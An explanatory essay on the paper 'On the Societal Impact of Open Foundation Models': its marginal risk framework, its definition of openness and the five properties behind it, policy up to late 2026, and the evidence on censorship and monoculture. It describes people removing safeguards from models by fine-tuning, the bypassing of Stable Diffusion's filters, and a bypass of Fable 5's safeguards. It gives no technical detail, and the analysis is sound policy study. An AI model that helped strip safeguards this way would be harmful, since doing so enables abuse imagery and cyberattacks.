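# "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models": the paper, its authors and its claims about openness

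## Who wrote the paper, where it came from and what it argues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* is a position paper about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 23 colleagues wrote the paper, released it as a preprint on 27 February 2024 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that publishing weights has real benefits, with caveats, and that for most kinds of misuse, researchers had not yet shown how much publication adds to the existing danger.

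Some terms recur throughout:

- A foundation model is a model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses, such as a large language model or an image generator.
- Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it.
- An open-weight model is a foundation model whose weights are widely available. The paper's own term is "open foundation model".
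- A closed model is any other foundation model.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does.
- Inference is running a trained model to get outputs.
- An API is an interface through which users send requests to a model that stays on its provider's servers.
- Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as closed models or web search. It does not mean a small risk.
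- Algorithmic monoculture is the dependence of many products or decisions on the same model, so that its faults appear everywhere at once.

### From GPT-2 to the Science article

In an appendix, Kapoor and colleagues trace the dispute over releasing weights back to GPT-2, a series of four language models that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried about mass disinformation, so it released the models in order of size and held back the largest until November. It found no evidence of misuse in the meantime.

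Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022 with filters against sexual images. Users who had the weights easily bypassed them, and pornographic offshoots spread across the internet, some depicting real people without their consent. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights soon leaked, and US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive with their concerns.

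That September, two research centres, one at Princeton and one at Stanford, held a workshop on open models. Klyman names 13 speakers in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, and eight of them became co-authors of the paper: Joelle Pineau of Meta, who gave the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Peter Henderson of Princeton, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Peter Cihon of GitHub and Daniel Ho of Stanford. Ho asked whether foundation models add enough risk, compared with a world without them, to justify regulating them, and whether open models need separate rules. William Isaac of Google DeepMind, who did not become a co-author, reminded the audience that releasing highly capable systems has downsides.

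In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set a deadline for a report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report.

In December ten of the people connected with the workshop published a Stanford issue brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). It listed three benefits of open models: they distribute power, catalyse innovation and ensure transparency. The later paper has five, mostly because it separates science from innovation and splits the distribution of power into two claims, one about who decides how a model may behave and one about markets. The brief already had the marginal risk question in its final form, comparing open models with closed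 models and older technologies. That same week, Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan used a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, to announce a more in-depth paper with a broad group of experts. Everyone who wrote the brief also signed that paper except Marietje Schaake, of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center.

The preprint followed in February 2024 and the conference version in July. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation. In the proceedings version, *Position*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) revised the abstract only slightly, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 as an example. On 11 October 2024, *Science* published *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a three-page article by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024). It belongs with the issue brief, which has the same title and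 the same ten authors. It mainly argues that regulations may burden developers of open models more than other developers, even when the rules never mention open models.

### Authors, funders and interests

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) has 25 authors from 16 organisations, according to its project page. Kapoor and Bommasani are equal lead authors, and most of the others worked at universities, including Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley. The paper's funding came in part from the AI2050 programme at Schmidt Futures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Hoffman-Yee grants of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

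Several authors worked for organizations with a stake in openness. Meta and EleutherAI publish model weights, Hugging Face distributes them, GitHub hosts open-source code, and Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative come out of the open-source movement. No author worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose leading models were closed. According to a note on the first page, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their employers.

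The interest remains despite the note, and it might affect how the work is received. In Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, Maffulli told readers on the day of release that the evidence of marginal risk was insufficient and that the risk was low in some cases. He left out the case in which he and his co-authors had found it considerable. The paper, whose authors include people from Meta and Hugging Face, includes that case in full. Its appendix gives a reason for each mark it awards to earlier research, so sceptical readers can check the marks.

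### From properties to benefits and risks

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use. They derive both the benefits and the risks of open models from these properties.

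The same property of open models often creates both benefits and risks. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines so that patient records need not leave the building, but a fraudster can also run one privately, and the developer never sees the fraud. People can customise a model to work better in a language its makers neglected, or to remove its refusals. The authors therefore think each use has to be examined separately, because a list of what is good and bad about openness in general can't settle the matter.

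"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses misuse and benefits differently. Its authors designed a formal test for misuse, but they infer the benefits from the properties of open models, with caveats, and concede that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented.

### The marginal risk framework

The test adapts threat modelling, a routine practice in computer security in which analysts write down who might attack a system, how, and what stands in the way. An analyst takes one kind of misuse and works through six steps:

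1. Threat: say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this misuse there would be without open models.
3. Existing defences: establish what already protects people, again without open models.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add to that baseline.
5. Ease of defence: estimate how well new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
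6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions on which all of this depends.

Biological weapons show why the second and fourth steps matter. If a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little, and the harder barriers, such as laboratory skill and equipment, remain.

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and assessed it against the six steps. Six of the studies were incomplete. Gopal and colleagues (2023) had warned that open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic pathogens, but did not compare the models with information available on the internet. Musser (2023) had shown that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of spreading it, which is probably higher than the cost of writing it. Only the study by Thiel and colleagues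 (2023), on child sexual abuse material, was complete. Among other things, they had gathered evidence of how rare computer-generated material had been before.

The sample is thin, with only seven studies, one per topic, all chosen by the authors who assessed them. Some of the seven also never set out to compare open models with anything. The authors say that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. They can fairly claim that in early 2024 most of the works people cited for the dangers of open models did not, on their own, show that openness increased those dangers. The lack of a measurement is not evidence that the added risk is small, so the paper does not clear open models of adding risk.

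### Two worked cases

The authors applied the test themselves to two kinds of misuse, and it gave opposite answers.

They found considerable marginal risk for digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs; a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people with no skill could use it. Users can also remove the guardrails from open models, which providers of closed models can enforce. Defence looked hard as well, since many of the models run on an iPhone or a laptop and nobody can recall them. The authors thought it more practical to target the models fine-tuned to make such pictures and the sites that spread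 them.

They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. The authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded in automating the work with an open model. Closed models were not an obvious obstacle either, because honest programmers also ask for flaws in code, and a provider watching its API would struggle to tell their requests from an attacker's. The authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of code from a recently disclosed vulnerability, and both found the flaw. Defenders could also use language models to widen the coverage of their own fuzzers.

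This verdict dates from early 2024 and came with the stated assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Those assumptions look much weaker in late 2026. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, so any lead defenders get from closed models is about that long. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyber exploits on its own. An American developer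 had judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

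The committees are arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, and the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from a competitor of Zhipu, so these claims deserve some skepticism. But the US standards institute NIST also rates the Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. In 2024, the comparison with closed models made openness look almost irrelevant to hacking. Now it suggests that openness matters. If a developer withholds a model because of what it can do to computer networks, and anyone can download its equal a few months later, then releasing that equal has added risk. The paper's method can account for this, but its 2024 answer on hacking no longer holds.

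### What the framework leaves out, and the trouble with baselines

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their framework. It has no method for weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks, and it ignores what is lost when a model is not released, so it cannot determine by itself whether anyone should release one. It covers only known risks. It can show that, for example, model developers and social networks need to coordinate against non-consensual intimate imagery, but it cannot make them do so. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over. The framework also leaves out accidents, because it defines marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse.

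A more damaging criticism is that every new model can look safe when compared with the riskiest models already available, even as the total danger becomes unacceptable. If each of ten successive models raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the one before, each step is small, but the total rise is 63 per cent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, makes this argument about the safety policies of large AI developers. Some developers use existing models as the baseline, others use the world before modern AI, and they are inconsistent about saying which.

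*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses a stronger version of the marginal risk argument, in which a company reserves the right to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk sensible in general, but objects that companies cannot easily judge a competitor's model, that some harms grow with the number of users whatever the competitor does, and that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

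Both criticisms concern company policies rather than open weights, and they apply less to the 2024 paper than one might expect. The paper uses several baselines, including web search and other technology from before the current models. In the second and third steps, the analyst also has to imagine a world with no open models, so a new open model cannot pass just because an earlier one was equally bad. The paper is weaker where it compares open models with closed ones. As closed models become more dangerous, an open model of the same ability adds less risk by comparison, and Kapoor and colleagues do not say which baseline should take priority when comparisons with web search and closed models lead to different conclusions.

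NTIA recognized the problem in *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of the report that the 2023 executive order had called for. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Yet a few paragraphs later it counted a risk as marginal only if future open models would bring it "over and above" those already released. This definition is reasonable for deciding on a ban, because a ban cannot recall weights that are already out, but as a measure of accumulated danger it has the fault that the critics describe.

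### From NTIA's report to the policy of late 2026

NTIA published its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the same month as the ICML conference. The report used marginal analysis throughout and cited Kapoor and colleagues for it. It is hard to say how much the paper influenced this choice, because many of the 332 public comments NTIA received also asked for marginal analysis. These included one from Bommasani and colleagues and others from Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, three organizations that employed co-authors of the paper.

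NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, but to leave developers free to publish in the meantime. It wanted that evidence to include how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It also recognized that if the government waits, proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its release.

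Two years later, the United States does review new models before release, but apparently not open ones. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework, which officials showed to companies in August and declined to publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and expressly does not restrict open models after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, also wrote that open-weight models "appear to have been left out", and pointed out that the exclusion would cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models were unhappy because customers might come to prefer closed models that carry a kind of government approval. Officials told companies that they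 were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The government has treated closed models much more harshly. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, which nobody can do with weights that are already on other people's computers.

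The government has other tools for dealing with Chinese open-weight models. An interviewee in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called restrictions on their use a separate fight over access and procurement, which was still under negotiation in August. Zhou (2026) reported in a newsletter article, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, that by mid-October the government had not imposed a blanket ban or put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist for copying the capabilities of American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommended, among other things, that the United States build a competitive open-weight alternative and find out which Chinese models American companies are running.

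## The definition of an open model and its five properties

Kapoor and colleagues spell out their definition of an open model in five clauses:

- Users must be able to get the weights themselves. Answers from a server are not enough.
- The developer need not release anything else, such as code, training data or computing power.
- The weights must be widely available, though the developer may exclude some users, for example by age.
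- The developer need not release the model in stages.
- The developer may forbid some uses.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" gives no number for "widely", though whether a model counts as open can depend on that word. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers, who had to apply through a form, so LLaMA was arguably closed on the day of its release. It became open when the weights leaked and people shared them over peer-to-peer networks, because openness depends on who can get a copy, regardless of what the developer intended.

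### Open-weight models and open-source AI

This definition is much looser than the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition for software has ten conditions, including that a program must come with its source code and that its licence must not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. Kapoor and colleagues allow restrictions that would break the rule against discrimination, such as an age limit, a ban on military use, or the clause in Meta's Llama 2 licence that shuts out companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

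The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI in late 2024. According to InfoQ (2024), people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. For that they need its parameters, the complete code for training it and processing its data, and detailed information about the data. The Initiative also lists the training data itself, where the law allows sharing it.

Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, named Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI and Llama and Mixtral as models that fall short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information the Initiative asks for. People who download such a model can run and change it, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or check what its developer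 trained it on.

### Why the authors draw a single line

In their 2023 issue brief, Bommasani and colleagues arranged the options for releasing a model in seven steps from closed to open, adapted from earlier work by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. In the first step, only the developer can use the model, as with Google DeepMind's Flamingo. In the next three, the public can use it through a web page (Inflection's Pi), through an API (GPT-4), or through an API that also allows fine-tuning (GPT-3.5). In the last three, the weights can be downloaded, either alone (Llama 2), with data and code but restrictions on use (BLOOM), or with data and code and no such restrictions (GPT-NeoX).

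Kapoor and colleagues divide this scale between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a dichotomy they call "reductive, but useful". They divide it there because a developer who discovers misuse can restrict or block access up to GPT-3.5's step, but not from Llama 2's step onwards. Releasing the data as well makes a great difference to researchers but does not change who controls the model.

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to the two-way split between open and closed models. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and they doubt that one category should cover them all. They would rather decide on each release according to the model's demonstrated safety. But they also treat access to weights as what matters most for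 governance, because licence terms are so hard to enforce. Their objection therefore doesn't change which models count as open, but it does count against a single policy for all of them.

### Broader access

The first property is that more people can get the model. A developer can try to limit who gets it, but an application form like Meta's controls only the first download, not the copies people make afterwards.

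Hardware is a more effective limit. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory, which take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the memory needed for inference about 20 per cent higher, which makes 168 and 42 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor that cost about $25,000 when they wrote, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs three of them at 16 bits and one at 4 bits.

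The largest open models of 2026 are far bigger. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports in *Kimi K3* that its model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. With the 20 per cent on top, Kimi K3 needs about 1.9 terabytes of memory, or 14 of Nvidia's larger H200 processors. These would cost roughly $450,000 at early 2025 prices, not including the servers. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

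In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). By the same arithmetic, a 4-bit version would just fit on eight H100s.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. They say access also depends on money, hardware, technical skill, and whether things like documentation make the model useful. By that standard, a closed model can easily be more accessible than an open one. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT, while the GPUs for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000. Open models therefore offer "broader access" only if the phrase means access to the weights.

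Small models can run on cheap hardware. Solaiman and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. But small models are less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, and the best that fits on one server scored ten points below it.

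### Greater customisability

Someone who has the weights can change them. Fine-tuning adjusts them until the outputs resemble a set of new examples. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Pruning removes some of the parameters. NTIA points out that quantization, pruning and merging several models into one need no new data. All these techniques take far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

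Other companies do this quickly. Less than three weeks after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, NVIDIA (2026) published a version quantized for its own processors.

Changing a model can take more hardware than running it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times the size of its weights at 16 bits. Methods that train only a small number of weights need less hardware but sometimes give worse results.

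Users can also customise closed models to some extent. When the paper came out, OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. Fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards from both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

The difference is one of degree, but it is considerable. An API customer can use only the methods the provider offers, at the provider's price. The customer never gets a copy of the resulting model, so they can't prune it, study its internals or take it to another company.

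### Local adaptation and inference

An organisation that runs a model itself does not have to send data to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues consider this especially important in healthcare and finance, where rules or the sensitivity of the data may prevent staff from sharing it. The organisation can also fine-tune the model without sharing its data, which is useful because a company's most valuable training data is often confidential.

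Many users of open models never take up this advantage. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model hosts. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights. Hosted use is therefore large, but these figures leave out everyone who runs a model at home or in a company's own data centre, so we can't tell from them which practice is more common.

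A hospital that sends patient records to a company hosting an open model has to trust that company, much as it would have to trust the provider of a closed model. But it can choose among several hosts, and it can move the model in-house later. As a middle option, it can rent general-purpose cloud computers and install the model there, which gives it control over the software but not the physical machines.

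### Inability to rescind access

A developer can ask Hugging Face to delete a model's page but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copies and put them back online. Mistral had released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to take down.

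By contrast, Anthropic switched off two closed models under US export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

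The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of US organisations.

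Every user depended on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could withdraw the model, repair its safeguards and release it again. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

The episode also shows a risk of relying on closed models. Fable 5's users lost access without warning for 19 days, though nearly all of them had done nothing to cause it. It is also unclear whether the withdrawal kept anything dangerous out of circulation. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a line whose weights Moonshot AI publishes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but no order to an American company could have recalled those weights.

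In practice, some open models are harder to withdraw than others. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. Someone can hide a small model on a laptop indefinitely, but Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive processors, and a lawyer can send a takedown request to whoever rents them out.

### Inability to monitor or moderate use

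The developer of an open model doesn't know how people use it unless someone tells them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three situations. When a user runs the model on their own machine, nobody else necessarily knows it is running. A general cloud service such as Google Cloud knows who is renting its computers but not necessarily which model they have installed. A dedicated model host knows which model it is serving, so it can watch for misuse and block accounts, and the developer may be able to arrange this with the host.

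Moonshot AI has some leverage here. Kimi K3's licence requires a company to get a separate agreement before using the model commercially if the company sells access to models and its group takes in more than $20 million a year. That agreement could include a duty to monitor, although Willison mentions no such term.

Providers of closed models can monitor every request and cut off a user at any time, but this oversight has drawbacks. To investigate attempts to get round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". A bank that can't accept such terms has a good reason to run an open model locally, where the developer can't see how the bank, or a criminal, uses it.

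### Are the five properties independent?

Four cases that sit awkwardly between open and closed help to separate the properties.

| Case | Broad access to weights | Free customisation | Local use | Developer can't withdraw it | Developer can't monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with a fine-tuning API | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Locked model shipped on phones | No | No | Yes | Partly | By default |
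| Weights given only to vetted researchers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a recipient refuses | By default |
| Open model used through a host | Yes | Depends on the host | No | Yes | By default |

A model can offer local use and privacy without being open. The locked phone model has encrypted weights that the phone's owner can use but not extract. It runs locally, and the developer doesn't have to see any of the requests, but nobody outside the company can customise it. The developer can also replace it with an update, except on phones that stay offline.

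The vetted researchers have almost everything that users of an open model have. They can alter the weights, run them on their own machines and keep them after the developer has changed its mind. A contract may require them to delete their copies, and with only fifty researchers, the developer might be able to enforce this. But the weights can still leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023 after Meta shared them with approved researchers.

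Three of the properties require only a usable copy of the weights and suitable hardware: the freedom to customise the model, the ability to run it locally and the developer's inability to take it back. Broad access restates the paper's definition of openness, and it multiplies the effects of the other properties because more people have copies. The lack of monitoring is only a default, since a host can monitor its own customers and a locked device can send reports back to its maker.

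### Which benefits and risks come from which property

Kapoor and colleagues name the properties behind each benefit. They are less systematic about the risks, which they trace mainly to the developer's inability to monitor, moderate or revoke access. They also cite customisation and local use when discussing intimate imagery.

| Property | Benefits the authors derive from it | Part it plays in the risks |
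|---|---|---|
| Broader access | More people decide how models may behave; innovation; science; transparency; less market concentration | Limits on who may use the model fail |
| Greater customisability | More people decide how models may behave; innovation; science; less monoculture; more competition | Users can remove safeguards or adapt a model to a harmful purpose |
| Local adaptation and inference | Innovation, especially with confidential data | Harmful models run on ordinary devices |
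| Inability to rescind access | None | Misuse can continue after its discovery |
| Inability to monitor or moderate | None | The developer doesn't see the misuse |

The two entries of "None" seem too strict. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need a model that its developer can't retire. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" makes this point but lists it under access and customisation. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 would also have wanted a model its developer couldn't retire in June 2026. Users' privacy likewise depends partly on the developer's inability to monitor them.

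Some proposals aim to keep the benefits of openness without the risks. Fine-tuning through an API keeps the developer in control but allows less customisation. Giving weights to vetted researchers supports some kinds of science but does little for competition. Unrestricted customisation is harder to separate from the risks because it requires a full copy of the weights, which the developer has no sure way of getting back.

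## Claimed benefits for the distribution of power

Kapoor and colleagues claim that open weights spread power in three ways: more people get a say in how models behave, fewer products share the same faults, and companies face more competition. They put the last two under one heading, but the evidence for each is different.

### Who decides what a model may do

The first argument of Kapoor and colleagues has four premises:

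1. People increasingly get information and communicate through foundation models, so the limits on a model's behaviour matter to the public, much as the rules of social media platforms do.
2. Those limits should take account of the people they affect and the setting in which people use the model.
3. The developer of a closed model sets the limits alone.
4. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to follow different limits.

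"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concludes that open weights allow more variety in what counts as acceptable behaviour. This follows, but it does not satisfy the second premise, because the people who can retrain a model are mostly not the people it affects. The paper presents this benefit without a caveat, though it says earlier that users can fine-tune away a developer's safeguards.

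DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of the claim that open models distribute power. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, in January 2025. R1 avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The censorship is in the weights, so it persists when someone outside China runs the model.

DeepSeek seems to have added much of R1's censorship late in training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. V3 refused only 13 per cent, a much lower rate than R1's. R1 also still has the suppressed knowledge. For nearly all of the 99 most censored topics in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), its written reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than its final answer.

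In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer such questions. eWeek reported that Perplexity had said it couldn't use R1 without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. According to the model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and found no loss in mathematics or reasoning.

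Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, checked a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. It began as Meta's Llama 3.3, which answers questions about Chinese politics. It started refusing them after DeepSeek trained it further, then answered them again after more training by Perplexity. Three companies had set three policies on what was originally one model, as one would expect from the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

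But Perplexity had less control over its model than it thought. It had tested the model at 16-bit precision, which refused none of ten groups of sensitive topics, but was serving paying customers a copy quantized to 8 bits, which refused all ten. Perplexity fixed the problem in April 2025.

Most people seem to keep the defaults. R1 1776 had 57,030 downloads in a month of late 2025. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page showed 1.21 million for the original R1, about 21 times as many, though that count, apparently also monthly, may cover a different month. Hugging Face listed 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, so some other users may have changed it too. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since a company can download it once and serve it to millions. If that model is R1 1776, those users get Perplexity's rules instead of DeepSeek's, so they have gained a choice between companies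 but no direct say in either company's rules.

The most serious objection is that anyone who can remove a model's censorship can also remove its safeguards, so the real variety among open models includes behaviour that almost nobody would call acceptable. The two changes are technically much the same, because both involve training the model to stop refusing. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, and that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

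### Monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture raises the worry that many decisions will go wrong together. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. When employers judge independently, one can spot a good applicant whom another has missed.

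Bommasani and four colleagues considered the effect on applicants in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). If employers' systems share components, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If their rankings are unrelated, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. If all 20 use the same ranking, that chance is 75 per cent.

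Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk of many products relying on the same foundation model with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on computer processors that became public in 2018. The attacks threatened a huge number of machines at once because so many contained Intel or ARM-based chips. A flaw in a widely used foundation model could likewise spread to every product built on it. Open models are easier to customise, so the authors reason that products built on them may vary more in their behaviour.

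Customised products can still share the faults of their base model, just as two computers running different software can have the same faulty chip. R1 1776 had such a fault, and its old refusals came back when someone compressed it. People also customise rather few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned versions. A repair to an open model reaches only the users who install it.

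Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from a Stanford one. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. On average, the pair chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the Hugging Face data, against 13 per cent for random guessing, and 60 per cent of the time in the Stanford data, against 33 per cent.

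Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Among the open models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Building on a different open model therefore reduces the agreement a little, but most of it remains. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers.

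Kim and colleagues then simulated the job market with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings were independent and 75 per cent if every employer used the same one. Some of these rejections may be deserved, since a poor candidate should do badly under any sensible ranking. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more to choose from.

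The evidence is more contested for creative work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into vectors to measure how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among a single model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

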